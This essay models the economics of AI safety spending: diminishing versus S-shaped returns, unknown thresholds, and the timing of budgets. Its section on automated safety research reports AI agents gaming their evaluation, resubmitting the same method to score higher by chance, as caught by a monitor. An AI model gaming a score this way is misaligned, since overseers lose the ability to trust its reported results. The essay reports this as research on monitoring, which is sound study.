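Another described a medical equipment company that sent a trusted employee to trainings and hacker conferences until he could judge and hire real experts. The company did buy the rare skill, though it took some years. A defender of the essay answered that MIRI already routinely divided problems and relied on fewer trusted parts.

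### The case for diminishing returns

Cybersecurity economists argue that returns diminish because managers take the best opportunities first. The same argument applies to funders choosing among independent safety projects. Poor ranking doesn't make the curve S-shaped either. If a funder picks independent projects at random, each has the same expected return, so the expected benefit rises in a straight line. An S-shape requires something else, such as a fixed cost, dependence between projects, or learning that improves later choices.

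Searching for solutions can also have diminishing returns. A lab that tries many methods and keeps the best one gains less on average from each further try, because a new method only helps if it beats all the earlier ones. This holds for any distribution of results as long as the tries are independent.

People also correct failures as they appear. Imagine a system with two flaws, one that causes an accident in a tenth of all uses and another in one use out of a thousand. Engineers fix a flaw the first time it shows up. The expected accident rate after t uses is then

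0.1 × 0.9^t + 0.001 × 0.999^t

Suppose a system has two flaws, one that appears in 10 percent of uses and one that appears in 0.1 percent, and each is repaired the first time it appears. The expected failure rate starts at 10.1 percent and falls to 1.3 percent after 20 uses and 0.09 percent after 100, because the common flaw tends to show up first. Each further use lowers the rate by less than the one before, and this remains true with more flaws. Safety work that finds and repairs ordinary faults should therefore have diminishing returns.

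The argument fails for a flaw that first appears in the catastrophe itself. The expert in MIRI's dialogue accepts that fixing bugs as they come is sensible for software that can't destroy anything important. She worries about holes that ordinary testing never reveals because they show up only under attack. One of her critics replied that banks and payment companies tolerate a steady level of fraud because the losses are a small fraction of their costs. Humanity can't tolerate a steady level of losses when the loss is extinction, although smaller accidents with similar causes could still give a warning.

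### A problem solved once or a continuing cost

The two views also differ on what kind of problem safety is. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks how much safety a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems are "once-and-done". After engineers developed error-correcting codes, for example, they could keep using them against noisy signals at little cost. Other problems, such as computer security, are continuing, because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Most problems mix the two, requiring a large piece of research and then a smaller permanent cost.

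He measures both safety and capability by the resources invested in them, and calls the ratio of the two the safety tax. At a tax of 10 percent, developers spend ten cents on safety for every dollar they spend on capability. He expects the required tax to be low while a technology is weak, to peak while researchers are still working out how to make the technology safe, and then to settle at a long-run level. Coordination would be hardest around a high peak, particularly if it came suddenly or lasted long.

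If the amount of safety spending required rises, a budget that was adequate can fall below the threshold. In the example, spending 5.44 percent of GDP leaves 5 percent of the hazard when the curve's midpoint is 4 percent of GDP. If greater AI capability moves the midpoint to 6 percent, the same budget leaves 75 percent of the hazard.

Cotton-Barratt's main graphs treat systems as either safe or unsafe, which implies a sharp threshold. He then replaces this two-way split with contours, each joining the combinations of capability and safety investment that carry the same risk. At a fixed capability, closely spaced contours mean that most of the risk disappears over a narrow range of spending. He expects this where people understand the problem well and extra safety is mostly redundancy. Where they have little idea how hard the problem is, as perhaps with AI, he expects the contours to spread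 out. That spread reflects our uncertainty about the difficulty, so the true curve could still be steep.

### Evidence from automated safety research

Some recent experiments measure how results change with effort, for failures that researchers can test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run AI agents that proposed and tested ways to retrain smaller models. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

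The best score rose during the search for all ten failures. The winning methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, but could not test and revise it. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

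An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. At that rate, a team of five agents would have overtaken the best human idea after about $130 of model use, not counting the training hardware. The first results therefore didn't require a large fixed cost, although the agents relied on a frontier model and a research literature that others had already paid for.

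When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial survey of earlier work, the agents achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement on flattery, down from 29.4 percent. Preventing the agents from reading one another's results lowered the share from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each comparison rests on one run per condition, but both suggest that some spending makes other spending more productive. However, starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference, and larger training sets didn't raise scores.

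The study can't establish the shape of even this narrow curve. Its graphs show the best score so far, which can never fall. Chance also inflates the top score, because it is the highest from about 150 methods tried on each failure. The score is a geometric mean across several tests, so it is zero if any one of them fails to improve. This scoring introduces a small version of the p^n problem, but it was chosen because optimizing for only one test produced methods that did not generalize.

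In a more realistic trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. The agent's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which suggests that a modest effort can achieve much of what such an audit measures.

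These results don't measure how much the probability of catastrophe falls. Chen and colleagues say that their tests are only proxies for misbehavior in real use, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. Some dangerous failures have no test yet, and others may appear only after days of independent work. If safety requires eleven safeguards and one holds only 10 percent of the time, raising the other ten to 99 percent leaves the chance that all eleven hold at 9 percent, even though a study of those ten would show excellent returns.

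The agents also add a risk of cheating. A monitor detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeated submissions of the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that a system that tries harder to maximize its score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

Evidence on the effect of funding across the whole field is weaker still. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that money and research attention rarely move together, and that one often follows the other by years. Although it tracks attention rather than safety, lags that long would make it hard to link a year's results to that year's budget.

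### Current spending and proposed shares

Charitable spending on AI safety is growing fast from a very low base. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Toby Ord estimated that spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. The estimate for 2024 mentioned earlier was just over $100 million.

For 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* collects figures from individual funders. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. A running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, from $89 million to $266 million. At that pace, the increase over the full year would be around $350 million. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund between $20 million and $40 million. The three funders' 2026 figures add up to almost half a billion dollars,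 though some of the money may go to other causes.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, would add to this. It reportedly gave about $1 billion in 2025, but that seems to cover all its causes, and some of its AI grants are not public. A rough guess for charitable funding of AI safety in 2026 is $500 million to $1 billion. The estimate excludes governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, whose work may cost more than all of these grants.

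A billion dollars is about 0.0035 percent of US GDP. At that level of spending, the next dollar buys 0.7 cents' worth of safety on the example's logistic curve and $2.50 worth on the curve with the same midpoint where odds rise in proportion to effort. The billion would remove 0.0002 percent of the reducible hazard on the first curve and 0.09 percent on the second, and nobody could detect either reduction. Present spending is so low that whether the next dollar is worth spending depends on which curve is right, and results so far offer almost no way to tell.

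In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argue from the size of the danger and the neglect of safety, and describe the share as comparable to spending on capabilities. They don't claim that a third is a threshold for success, and they offer no curve linking the share to risk.

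Spending a third on safety and the other two-thirds on capabilities would be a safety tax of 50 percent in Cotton-Barratt's terms. A constant share makes sense if the safety investment a technology needs grows in proportion to investment in its capabilities. A threshold in absolute spending doesn't support any particular share, because a third could be far too little in a small industry and more than enough in a large one.

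Goldman Sachs projects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, most of it outside research budgets. Spending a third of that sum on safety would take about 1.2 percent of US GDP. On the example's curve, this would remove 0.3 percent of the reducible hazard, and total spending would have to be about three times as large before the benefits covered the cost.

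## When the location of the threshold is unknown

Nobody knows how much spending would make advanced AI safe, so a planner has to act on a belief about where the threshold lies. Averaging over the possible thresholds smooths the curve. For some beliefs this removes the S-shape and the marginal test works again, but for others the S-shape remains.

Suppose the hazard stays at its full level until spending reaches a threshold D, then disappears. At a budget of x the hazard remains only if D is larger than x, so the expected fraction remaining is

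L(x) = P(D > x)

Net benefit is linear in the hazard as well as in the stake, so the planner can again treat the expected hazard curve as if it were known. The slope of this curve is −f(x), where f is the probability density of the threshold per percentage point of GDP. Its second derivative is −f′(x), so the expected hazard is convex exactly when the density never rises with spending.

The first-order condition becomes f(x) = 1/G. If the stake is 10 percent of GDP a year, the next percentage point of spending must raise the chance of reaching the threshold by 10 percentage points.

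### What different beliefs imply

The exponential distribution has its highest density at zero. With a mean of 4 percent of GDP, the expected remaining hazard is e^(−x/4), which is the form Jones assumes for his hazard function. (His baseline effectiveness matches a mean of about 14.4 percent of GDP a year.) At G = 10, the first dollar returns $2.50, and returns fall to $1 at 4 ln 2.5, or 3.67 percent of GDP. A planner who starts at zero and follows the marginal test will find that budget, which has a 60 percent chance of reaching the threshold and a net gain of 2.33 percent of GDP.

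Suppose the stake is 10 percent of GDP and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8 percent of GDP. Each dollar then has an expected return of $1.25 until spending reaches 8 percent, and nothing after that. The best budget is the whole 8 percent, for an expected net gain of 2 percent of GDP. If the range ran from 0 to 12 percent, each dollar would return an expected 83 cents and the best budget would be zero. A planner with a uniform belief should spend up to the top of the range if the stake exceeds it, and otherwise spend nothing. This holds even if the range starts above zero, but the first dollars then return nothing, so a planner who judged by their return alone would spend nothing even when the full budget is worthwhile.

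A log-uniform belief gives equal probability to each doubling of the threshold between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. Writing w for ln(b/a), the density between the bounds is 1/(xw), and the chance of success is

ln(x/a)/w

Returns are logarithmic in this range, since every doubling of the budget adds the same chance of success. The density is zero below a and jumps up at a, so the expected curve starts flat. The best positive budget is G/w, and it beats zero only if G is greater than e × a × w, where e is about 2.718. With bounds of 1 and 16, the best budget jumps from zero to 2.72 percent of GDP at a stake of 7.54.

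Bell-shaped beliefs about the threshold have a density that rises to a peak and then falls, so the expected curve is S-shaped. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the threshold follows a bell curve, also has zero density at zero spending. Its peak moves toward zero as uncertainty grows but never reaches it.

| Belief about the threshold (% of GDP a year) | Return on the first dollar | Best budget | Chance of success | Net gain |
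|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 4 | $0 | 4 | 100% | 6.00 |
| Exponential, mean 4 | $2.50 | 3.67 | 60% | 2.33 |
| Uniform, 0 to 8 | $1.25 | 8 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Uniform, 2 to 6 | $0 | 6 | 100% | 4.00 |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 16 | $0 | 3.61 | 46% | 1.02 |
| Lognormal, median 4, log standard deviation 1 | $0 | 3.99 | 50% | 1.00 |

### The logistic curve as a belief

The logistic curve can also describe a sharp threshold whose location is unknown. The threshold's location then follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and centered at m, with a standard deviation of about 1.81/k. With k = 2 and m = 4, the planner believes the threshold is around 4 percent of GDP, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. The best budget is still 5.44 percent, but the remaining 5 percent of the hazard now represents a one-in-twenty chance that the spending achieves nothing.

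Lowering k from 2 to two-thirds triples the spread. The planner then pays for a larger margin of safety and gets less for it.

| k | Standard deviation | Best budget | Net gain | Net gain if thresholds below zero are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 5.44 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| 0.67 | 2.72 | 6.24 | 1.28 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.63 | 5.92 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 4.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The logistic distribution gives some probability to thresholds below zero (12 percent at k = 0.5). A negative threshold means that the hazard was gone before any spending, so spending has no benefit in that case. The last column shows the results if the planner rules out negative thresholds and scales up the other probabilities to match. The gain then shrinks more slowly as k falls, and a budget of about 6 percent of GDP is still worthwhile at k = 0.4. The best budget is zero when k is below about 0.37.

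So a planner who becomes less sure about the threshold may first raise the budget and later cut it to zero. The added uncertainty does not make the marginal test reliable again. With the midpoint at 4 and the stake at 10, the first dollar returns at most 70 cents for any width of the logistic belief, even if negative thresholds are ruled out.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

People who choose which research to fund face the same uncertainty. In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models for estimating the chance that extra effort will solve a problem of unknown difficulty. His accompanying essay gives examples of such problems, including building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts these with giving every child a laptop, which is hard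 but has a cost people can estimate.

His model has a sharp threshold, D. A problem is completely solved once the total resources spent on it, rather than the yearly flow, reach D, and not at all before then. When a problem's difficulty is uncertain even to an order of magnitude, he suggests a log-uniform belief about it as a rough approximation. He counts a problem as that uncertain if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30 percent chance of containing the true difficulty.

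A log-uniform belief passes this test only if its upper bound is at least about 2,150 times its lower bound, compared with 16 times for the 1-to-16 range in the table. A range that wide, centered on 4 percent of GDP, runs from about 0.086 to 186 percent. The best budget is then 1.30 percent of GDP, and the net gain is 2.24, more than with the narrower range. The gain is larger because the threshold now has a good chance of being very low and so cheap to reach, while the planner loses little by giving up on very high thresholds.

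Work that hasn't yet solved the problem also carries information, if people would recognize success. After spending z without success, they know that the difficulty exceeds z. For the log-uniform belief, the chance that the next unit of resources solves the problem becomes

1/(z × ln(b/z))

With b = 16, the chance per unit is 36 percent at z = 1, falls to 17 percent at about 5.9, and rises to 29 percent at 12. The late rise comes from assuming that 16 is certain to be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound and suits someone who knows nothing about the problem except how much effort has failed. The chance per unit is then α/z, where the constant α describes how thick the distribution's tail is, and it always falls as z grows.

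In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026), a researcher divides effort among approaches that may or may not be any good. A failure may mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, and the researcher can't tell which. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Similarly, a safety program that has produced little may have been working on the wrong ideas, in which case its failure is weaker evidence about where the threshold lies.

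*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the log-uniform model to warn against expecting one's own effort to be decisive. If others would spend z₀ and an extra push would raise the total to z₁, the push solves the problem with probability ln(z₁/z₀)/w. For a push from 3 to 5 percent of GDP, someone who treats 4 percent as the known threshold expects certain success, but under a log-uniform belief between 1 and 16 percent, the chance is only 18 percent.

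A point estimate can also undervalue spending. If the threshold is estimated at 4 percent of GDP, raising spending from 0.5 to 1 percent appears worthless. Under the wide log-uniform belief, which runs from 0.086 to 186 percent, the same increase has a 9 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If crossing it is worth 10 percent of GDP, that chance is worth 0.9 percent of GDP.

### Logarithmic returns across a whole field

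Cotton-Barratt extends the argument from one problem to a field with many, assuming that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains about as many problems as the last and yields about as much benefit, but takes ten times the resources to work through. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total resources therefore produces roughly the same benefit.

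Returns stay roughly logarithmic even when researchers know less about how difficult each problem is. In one spreadsheet example, researchers split their effort equally among 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. The marginal return at 1,000 units of effort is about one-quarter of the marginal return at 200 units, close to the one-fifth that logarithmic returns would give.

For evidence, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have also grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources. Logarithmic returns would produce either pattern, but so could other causes. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field, and mentions that Roland Wagner-Döbler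 found a square-root relationship in young fields, which also implies diminishing returns.

These examples count discoveries, and each new drug is useful on its own. If safeguards work only in combination, a field's output can grow steadily while the hazard hardly falls.

### Learning the threshold by small steps

Finding out where the threshold is could be worth a lot. A planner who knew it would spend exactly that amount if it were below the stake, and nothing otherwise. Knowing the threshold in advance would raise the average net gain from 2.33 to 6.33 percent of GDP a year under the exponential belief with a mean of 4, and from 4.03 to about 6 percent under the logistic belief with k = 2.

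Environmental economists have studied for decades how to learn about such thresholds. In their models, pollution or the use of a resource may trigger an abrupt change at an unknown level. Every level already passed without trouble is safe, but one cannot infer from this how close the threshold is. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit for an owner who draws down a reserve, such as a stock of fish. As long as the reserve stays above its lowest level so far, the owner runs no risk of crossing the tipping point and learns nothing about it.

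Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, found that a planner who ignores the risk of an abrupt event should steer pollution toward a single level from any starting point. But if the trigger level is unknown, there is an interval of levels at which the planner should hold pollution steady by emitting only as much as nature removes. Raising pollution would risk the event, while lowering it would give up income without avoiding any danger, since the current level has already proved safe.

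*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) builds this kind of learning into a numerical model of the climate and the economy. The policymaker observes the climate's response in each period and updates the estimate of where the threshold lies. The possibility of tipping lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Crossing the threshold changes the climate irreversibly in this model, but the policymaker survives and can adjust policy afterward.

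When crossing the threshold ends everything at once, taking small steps to find it has no value. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, prove this for a company that sends emails to a subscriber. The subscriber has a fixed, hidden tolerance and leaves forever the first time the company exceeds it. The best policy is to choose one number of emails and keep to it, rather than start with a few and add more as long as the subscriber stays.

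The argument compares sending y emails in one period and a larger number, z, in the next with sending z from the start. If the subscriber's tolerance is below y, the subscriber leaves under either plan. If the tolerance is at least y, z is already the best choice given that fact, so the company gains nothing by waiting. For example, if tolerance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and each email is equally valuable, the company should send five from the first day, even though half of all subscribers would leave immediately.

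A government deciding how far it could safely cut a large safety budget would be in a similar position if cutting too far caused an immediate catastrophe. Surviving a cut from 8 to 6 percent of GDP would show that 6 percent was enough, but not whether 5 percent was. The government would do best to decide in advance how much risk to accept for the savings and cut straight to the corresponding budget. In *Threatening thresholds?* (2017), Diekert reaches a similar conclusion for several users of a shared resource. If crossing the threshold is equally disastrous however far they overshoot, they should test its location at most once.

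Small steps become useful again if a mistake is survivable or a smaller mistake does less damage. Johari and Schmit also consider subscribers who only sometimes leave after a bad experience, in which case the company experiments until it is confident enough to settle on a number. Diekert finds that experimentation may be gradual when the damage depends on how far users exceed the threshold. In one case that Décamps and colleagues solve, the owner does best by drawing the reserve down very fast but continuously, instead of taking a large amount at once and perhaps overshooting the tipping point.

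A company with many subscribers can also learn from losing some of them, but humanity can't correct its safety budget after going extinct.

When a catastrophe can come long after the threshold is crossed, its absence so far is even weaker evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models a random delay between the crossing and the catastrophe, so a catastrophe may already be under way while everything looks normal. The best policy in this model can pause experimentation and resume it later. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) studies a tipping point that makes a catastrophe more likely once it is passed, but no one knows when that has happened.

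AI safety resembles this last case if the hazard is small. In Jones's baseline, even unlimited spending lowers the probability of extinction over a decade from 1 to 0.5 percent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its budget is below a sharp threshold. Ten years without a catastrophe should lower that estimate to 49.9 percent. If the same probabilities applied in every decade, a century without one would lower it to 48.7 percent.

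Learning by small steps therefore requires a signal other than the catastrophe itself, such as a test result or minor accident that reliably shows how close a system is to the threshold.

### Does uncertainty restore marginal analysis?

One could object that sharp thresholds and S-shaped curves matter only when people know roughly where they are. On this view, someone who has no idea where they are should expect smooth, diminishing returns and can safely think at the margin. Cotton-Barratt's Pareto model supports the objection. If people know only that the effort so far has failed, the probability density for the threshold's location falls from the present level of spending onward, and the marginal test works.

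But people usually know more than that, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. Someone without a good estimate of how hard fusion is can still be almost certain that another $100 won't solve it today. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet a second million dollars clearly couldn't have delivered one to billions of people. If someone is sure that small budgets will fail but thinks larger ones might succeed, their probability density for the threshold must rise somewhere.

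The same thing happens if safety depends on more than one discovery. Suppose researchers need two, the second building on the first, and the cost of each has an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 percent of GDP. Either discovery alone would have diminishing returns. The total cost has a mean of 4 percent, but its density, x × e^(−x/2)/4, rises from zero until spending reaches 2 percent of GDP. At G = 10, the first dollar returns nothing, net benefit reaches a local minimum at 0.52 percent of GDP, and the best budget is 5.09 percent, with a gain of 2.13. Cotton-Barratt gives a related example, in which a task of unknown difficulty is combined with a routine part that costs a known 1,000 units. The total cost then can't be below 1,000, and returns aren't logarithmic just above it.

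Uncertainty can also lead a planner who follows the marginal test to start spending but stop too early. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that safety is easy, with an exponential threshold averaging 1 percent of GDP, and a three-in-four chance that the logistic belief with k = 2 and m = 4 is right. The first dollar returns about $2.50, so the planner starts spending. The return on each additional dollar falls below a dollar at 0.95 percent of GDP, and the planner stops there with a gain of 0.60. The best budget is 5.29 percent, more than five times as large, with a gain of 4.17.

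The objection is closer to the truth when uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude. If the belief about the threshold is lognormal with a median of 4 percent of GDP and a log standard deviation of 2, the middle two-thirds of the probability runs from about 0.5 to 30 percent. The expected curve is still S-shaped, but the lower solution of the first-order condition is only 0.0029 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 million a year in the United States. Charitable funding for AI safety may already be near that level. Above that level, the marginal test leads to the best budget, which is 1.85 percent of GDP.

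How the test performs at present spending depends on how much probability the belief gives to low thresholds. At a billion dollars a year, the next dollar returns $1.16 under this lognormal belief. It returns nothing under the log-uniform belief that starts at 0.086 percent of GDP, about $25 billion a year, and about $310 under a log-uniform belief that starts at a billion dollars and covers four orders of magnitude. People who hold these beliefs would all say they have little idea how hard the problem is, but they disagree about whether a few billion dollars a year could be enough.

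## Spending spread over time

The calculations so far treat safety spending as one budget repeated every year. Over many years, the result also depends on how long the protection lasts. Guards and monitoring teams protect people only while someone pays them, so the hazard depends on current spending. A better method for training AI systems keeps working after the project ends, so the hazard depends on the knowledge built up by past spending. An S-shaped curve favors uneven spending when protection depends on current spending. When protection depends on accumulated knowledge, the curve can make the best policy depend on how much knowledge a society already has.

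### Alternating between zero and a large budget

Suppose the hazard in each year depends only on that year's spending, and a government can afford an average of 2.56 percent of GDP a year. Spending that amount every year removes about 5 percent of the reducible hazard. Spending 5.11 percent every other year and nothing in between costs the same, but removes 90 percent of the reducible hazard in half the years, or about 45 percent on average.

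| Schedule | Average cost (% of GDP a year) | Average hazard removed | Net benefit at G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every year | 1 | 0.2% | −0.98 |
| 5.11 percent in about one year out of five | 1 | 18% | +0.76 |
| 2.56 percent every year | 2.56 | 5% | −2.03 |
| 5.11 percent every other year | 2.56 | 45% | +1.95 |
| 5.44 percent every year | 5.44 | 95% | +4.03 |

The 5.11 figure comes from the same tangent line used to find where the best budget jumps. A government can reach any point on that line by changing the share of years in which it spends. So a low limit on average spending no longer makes zero the best budget, though a limit on each year's spending can.

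Without a limit on average spending, alternating never beats the best steady budget. A mixed schedule's net benefit is the average of the net benefits of its years, so it can't exceed that of the best year. At G = 10, a government that can afford 5.44 percent should spend it every year.

Marketing researchers worked this out for advertising, where a few advertisements may go unnoticed and a heavy campaign may sell a lot. *Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models* (Feinberg, 1992) describes a 1971 result by Maurice Sasieni. If sales respond to advertising with diminishing returns, steady spending is best in the long run. If the response is S-shaped and the best average budget is below the tangency point, the firm should switch between spending nothing and spending at that point as fast as it can. *Advertising Pulsing Policies for Generating Awareness for New Products* (Mahajan and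 Muller, 1986) compares even spending with several kinds of pulsed spending. Feinberg says the model it uses depends largely on rejecting diminishing returns.

The evidence for rejecting diminishing returns was thin. Feinberg cites a 1980 review that found little reason to do so, and notes that the data often favored spreading advertising evenly, though not conclusively. Advertisers had not settled the shape of their curve even though they can measure sales every week, and a government that cannot observe its hazard has much less evidence about its own.

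### What limits alternation

One might expect alternation to work better if some protection carries over into the years without spending. In fact, carry-over weakens it. Feinberg added a smoothed level of advertising, z, that follows actual spending, u, with a delay:

dz/dt = a(u − z)

Sales respond to z instead of u. If spending switches between high and low levels very quickly, z hardly moves from its average, and the result is about the same as steady spending. Feinberg shows that with an S-shaped response, the best policy can be to switch at a moderate speed, so that z has time to rise and fall.

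The same equation can describe a safety program that needs time to hire people and loses them gradually after funding stops. If the average lag is one year (a = 1), a government that alternates yearly between spending 0 and 5.11 percent of GDP removes about 10 percent of the hazard on average, instead of 45 percent. With five years on and five years off, it removes about 33 percent. Monthly switching gives almost the same result as steady spending.

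Restarting a program also costs money. If each restart costs 2 percent of GDP for recruitment and repairs, alternating every year adds 1 percent of GDP to the average yearly cost and halves the net benefit in the table. Alternating every five years would add only 0.2 percent but leave people exposed for five years at a time.

In Jones's model, each extra unit of spending hurts more than the last, but this matters less here. With his utility function, giving up 5.11 percent of income in half the years hurts about as much as giving up 2.69 percent every year would if every unit hurt equally. Giving up 2.56 percent every year hurts as much as 2.62 percent would on the same basis. The difference between 2.69 and 2.62 percent is tiny beside the extra 40 percent of the hazard that alternation removes. It would be large if the threshold were half of income, though borrowing between years could reduce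 it.

A more serious limit is that danger may not be spread evenly over time. If a catastrophe can strike at only one moment and nobody knows when, an alternating program has an even chance of running at that moment. If people can see the moment coming, they should save their money for it. If the danger comes from opponents who can watch the schedule and wait, such as thieves trying to steal a model, they will attack in an off year, and the alternating program may achieve nothing.

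### Skiba's threshold

Economists have studied the second case, in which past spending builds a stock, mainly for physical capital. *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (Skiba, 1978) considers a planner who divides output between consumption and investment forever. Production has increasing returns when capital is scarce and diminishing returns when it is plentiful. A country with little capital gets so little from each new machine that it may do best to consume its output and let its capital run down. With more capital, it may do best to keep investing.

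There can be a critical capital stock, often called a Skiba point. Countries that start above it build up to a high long-run level, and countries that start below it decline. At the critical stock, the planner is usually indifferent between the two paths.

According to *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2019), Skiba suggested that this point exists, and Dechert and Nishimura proved it for a certain range of discount rates in a discrete-time model, in *A complete characterization of optimal growth paths in an aggregated model* (1983). Colin Clark's 1971 work on renewable resources may contain the earliest analysis of such a threshold.

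Akao and colleagues show how the critical stock depends on the discount rate, which measures how much less the planner values consumption next year than consumption now. At very low discount rates there is no critical stock, and every country with some capital should build. As the rate rises, a critical stock appears at zero and increases. At a high enough rate it reaches the high long-run level, and above that rate every country should let its capital run down.

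The high level is certainly worth keeping if the discount rate is no higher than the greatest average return that any capital stock can earn, and certainly not if the rate exceeds the greatest marginal return. In one numerical example, these limits are 12.6 and 16.3 percent. Between them, whether the high level is worth keeping depends on how strongly people dislike changes in consumption, because a planner who wants smooth consumption is less willing to run capital down.

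### The example with a stock of knowledge

The following calculation applies Skiba's idea to the logistic hazard curve. It is a derivation from the example, not a published result about AI.

Let S be the stock of safety knowledge, measured by the yearly budget needed to maintain it. A stock of 5, for instance, lasts as long as society spends 5 percent of GDP a year. If a fraction d of the knowledge becomes obsolete each year, the stock changes according to

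dS/dt = d(x − S)

This is Feinberg's smoothing equation with a new interpretation. The remaining hazard is L(S), with k = 2 and m = 4 as before. Under a constant budget, S eventually equals x, so in the long run hazard depends on spending according to the original curve.

Suppose a tenth of the stock becomes obsolete each year, the discount rate ρ is 3 percent, and society can spend at most 10 percent of GDP a year. Raising the stock by one unit then costs 10 percent of GDP once, plus 1 percent of GDP a year for upkeep. At 3 percent interest, the money tied up costs another 0.3 percent a year. The yearly cost of a unit of knowledge is therefore 1 + ρ/d, or 1.3, and the first-order condition for the long-run stock becomes

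GkL(1 − L) = 1 + ρ/d

At G = 10 this has two solutions, S = 2.71 and S = 5.29. As before, the lower one is a minimum and the upper one is the target. Because costs are proportional to spending, the planner should either spend as much as possible until the stock reaches the upper solution, or spend nothing and let the stock decay. The planner must compare the total discounted benefits and costs of the two paths to choose between them.

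| Stake G (% of GDP a year) | Upper solution | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.98 | Let the stock decay from any starting level |
| 6.5 | 5.03 | Build if the stock starts above 3.10 |
| 7 | 5.08 | Build if the stock starts above 1.89 |
| 7.5 | 5.12 | Build if the stock starts above 0.69 |
| 8 | 5.16 | Build from any starting level |
| 10 | 5.29 | Build from any starting level |

With a yearly budget and no stock, the best policy changed at a single stake, 5.67. When spending builds a stock of knowledge, the best policy for stakes between about 6.2 and 7.8 depends on how much knowledge society starts with, because society can't turn knowledge back into money. At a stake of G = 7, a society that already has a stock of 5.08 should maintain it, because the future benefits minus upkeep are worth about 40 percent of a year's GDP, compared with 18 percent if it stops paying and lets the knowledge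 fade. For a society with no knowledge, building the same stock would produce a net loss of about 20 percent of a year's GDP.

The critical stock can be too small to have a noticeable benefit. At G = 7, it is 1.89, which removes only 1.4 percent of the hazard. A society just above that level should spend 10 percent of GDP a year for five years and about 5 percent a year after that, while a society just below it should spend nothing. If a society with a full stock stopped spending, its knowledge would fall below the critical level after about ten years, and rebuilding would no longer be worthwhile.

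Near the critical stock, choosing the wrong path reduces the net benefit only slightly, as does choosing the wrong budget when the stake is near the jump. But the long-run hazard is about 10 percent of its original level on one path and 100 percent on the other.

At the stake of 10 used elsewhere, a planner with a discount rate of 3 percent builds even from a stock of zero, so the starting stock doesn't affect whether it builds. A critical stock appears only when the discount rate is just under 6 percent or higher. Akao and colleagues found the same sequence for capital.

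By contrast, alternating between spending and not spending has almost no value here. A tenth of the knowledge becomes obsolete each year, so the average lag is ten years. Spending 5.11 percent of GDP for five years and then nothing for five years would remove about 6 percent of the hazard on average, barely more than steady spending does.

### Clear and polluted lakes

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem in detail. Farms around a shallow lake release phosphorus, which benefits farming but feeds algae. Above a certain concentration, the lake's sediment releases phosphorus of its own. In the standard model, the concentration P follows

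dP/dt = u − bP + P²/(1 + P²)

where u is the inflow from farms, b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, and the last term is an S-shaped release from the sediment. A manager weighs the benefit of farming against the damage from pollution, whose importance depends on a cost parameter c.

For some parameters the lake has two long-run outcomes, one clear and one polluted. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) describes the Skiba point between them, where the manager has two equally good strategies, each leading to a different outcome. The best achievable value has a kink at this point, so its slope isn't defined there.

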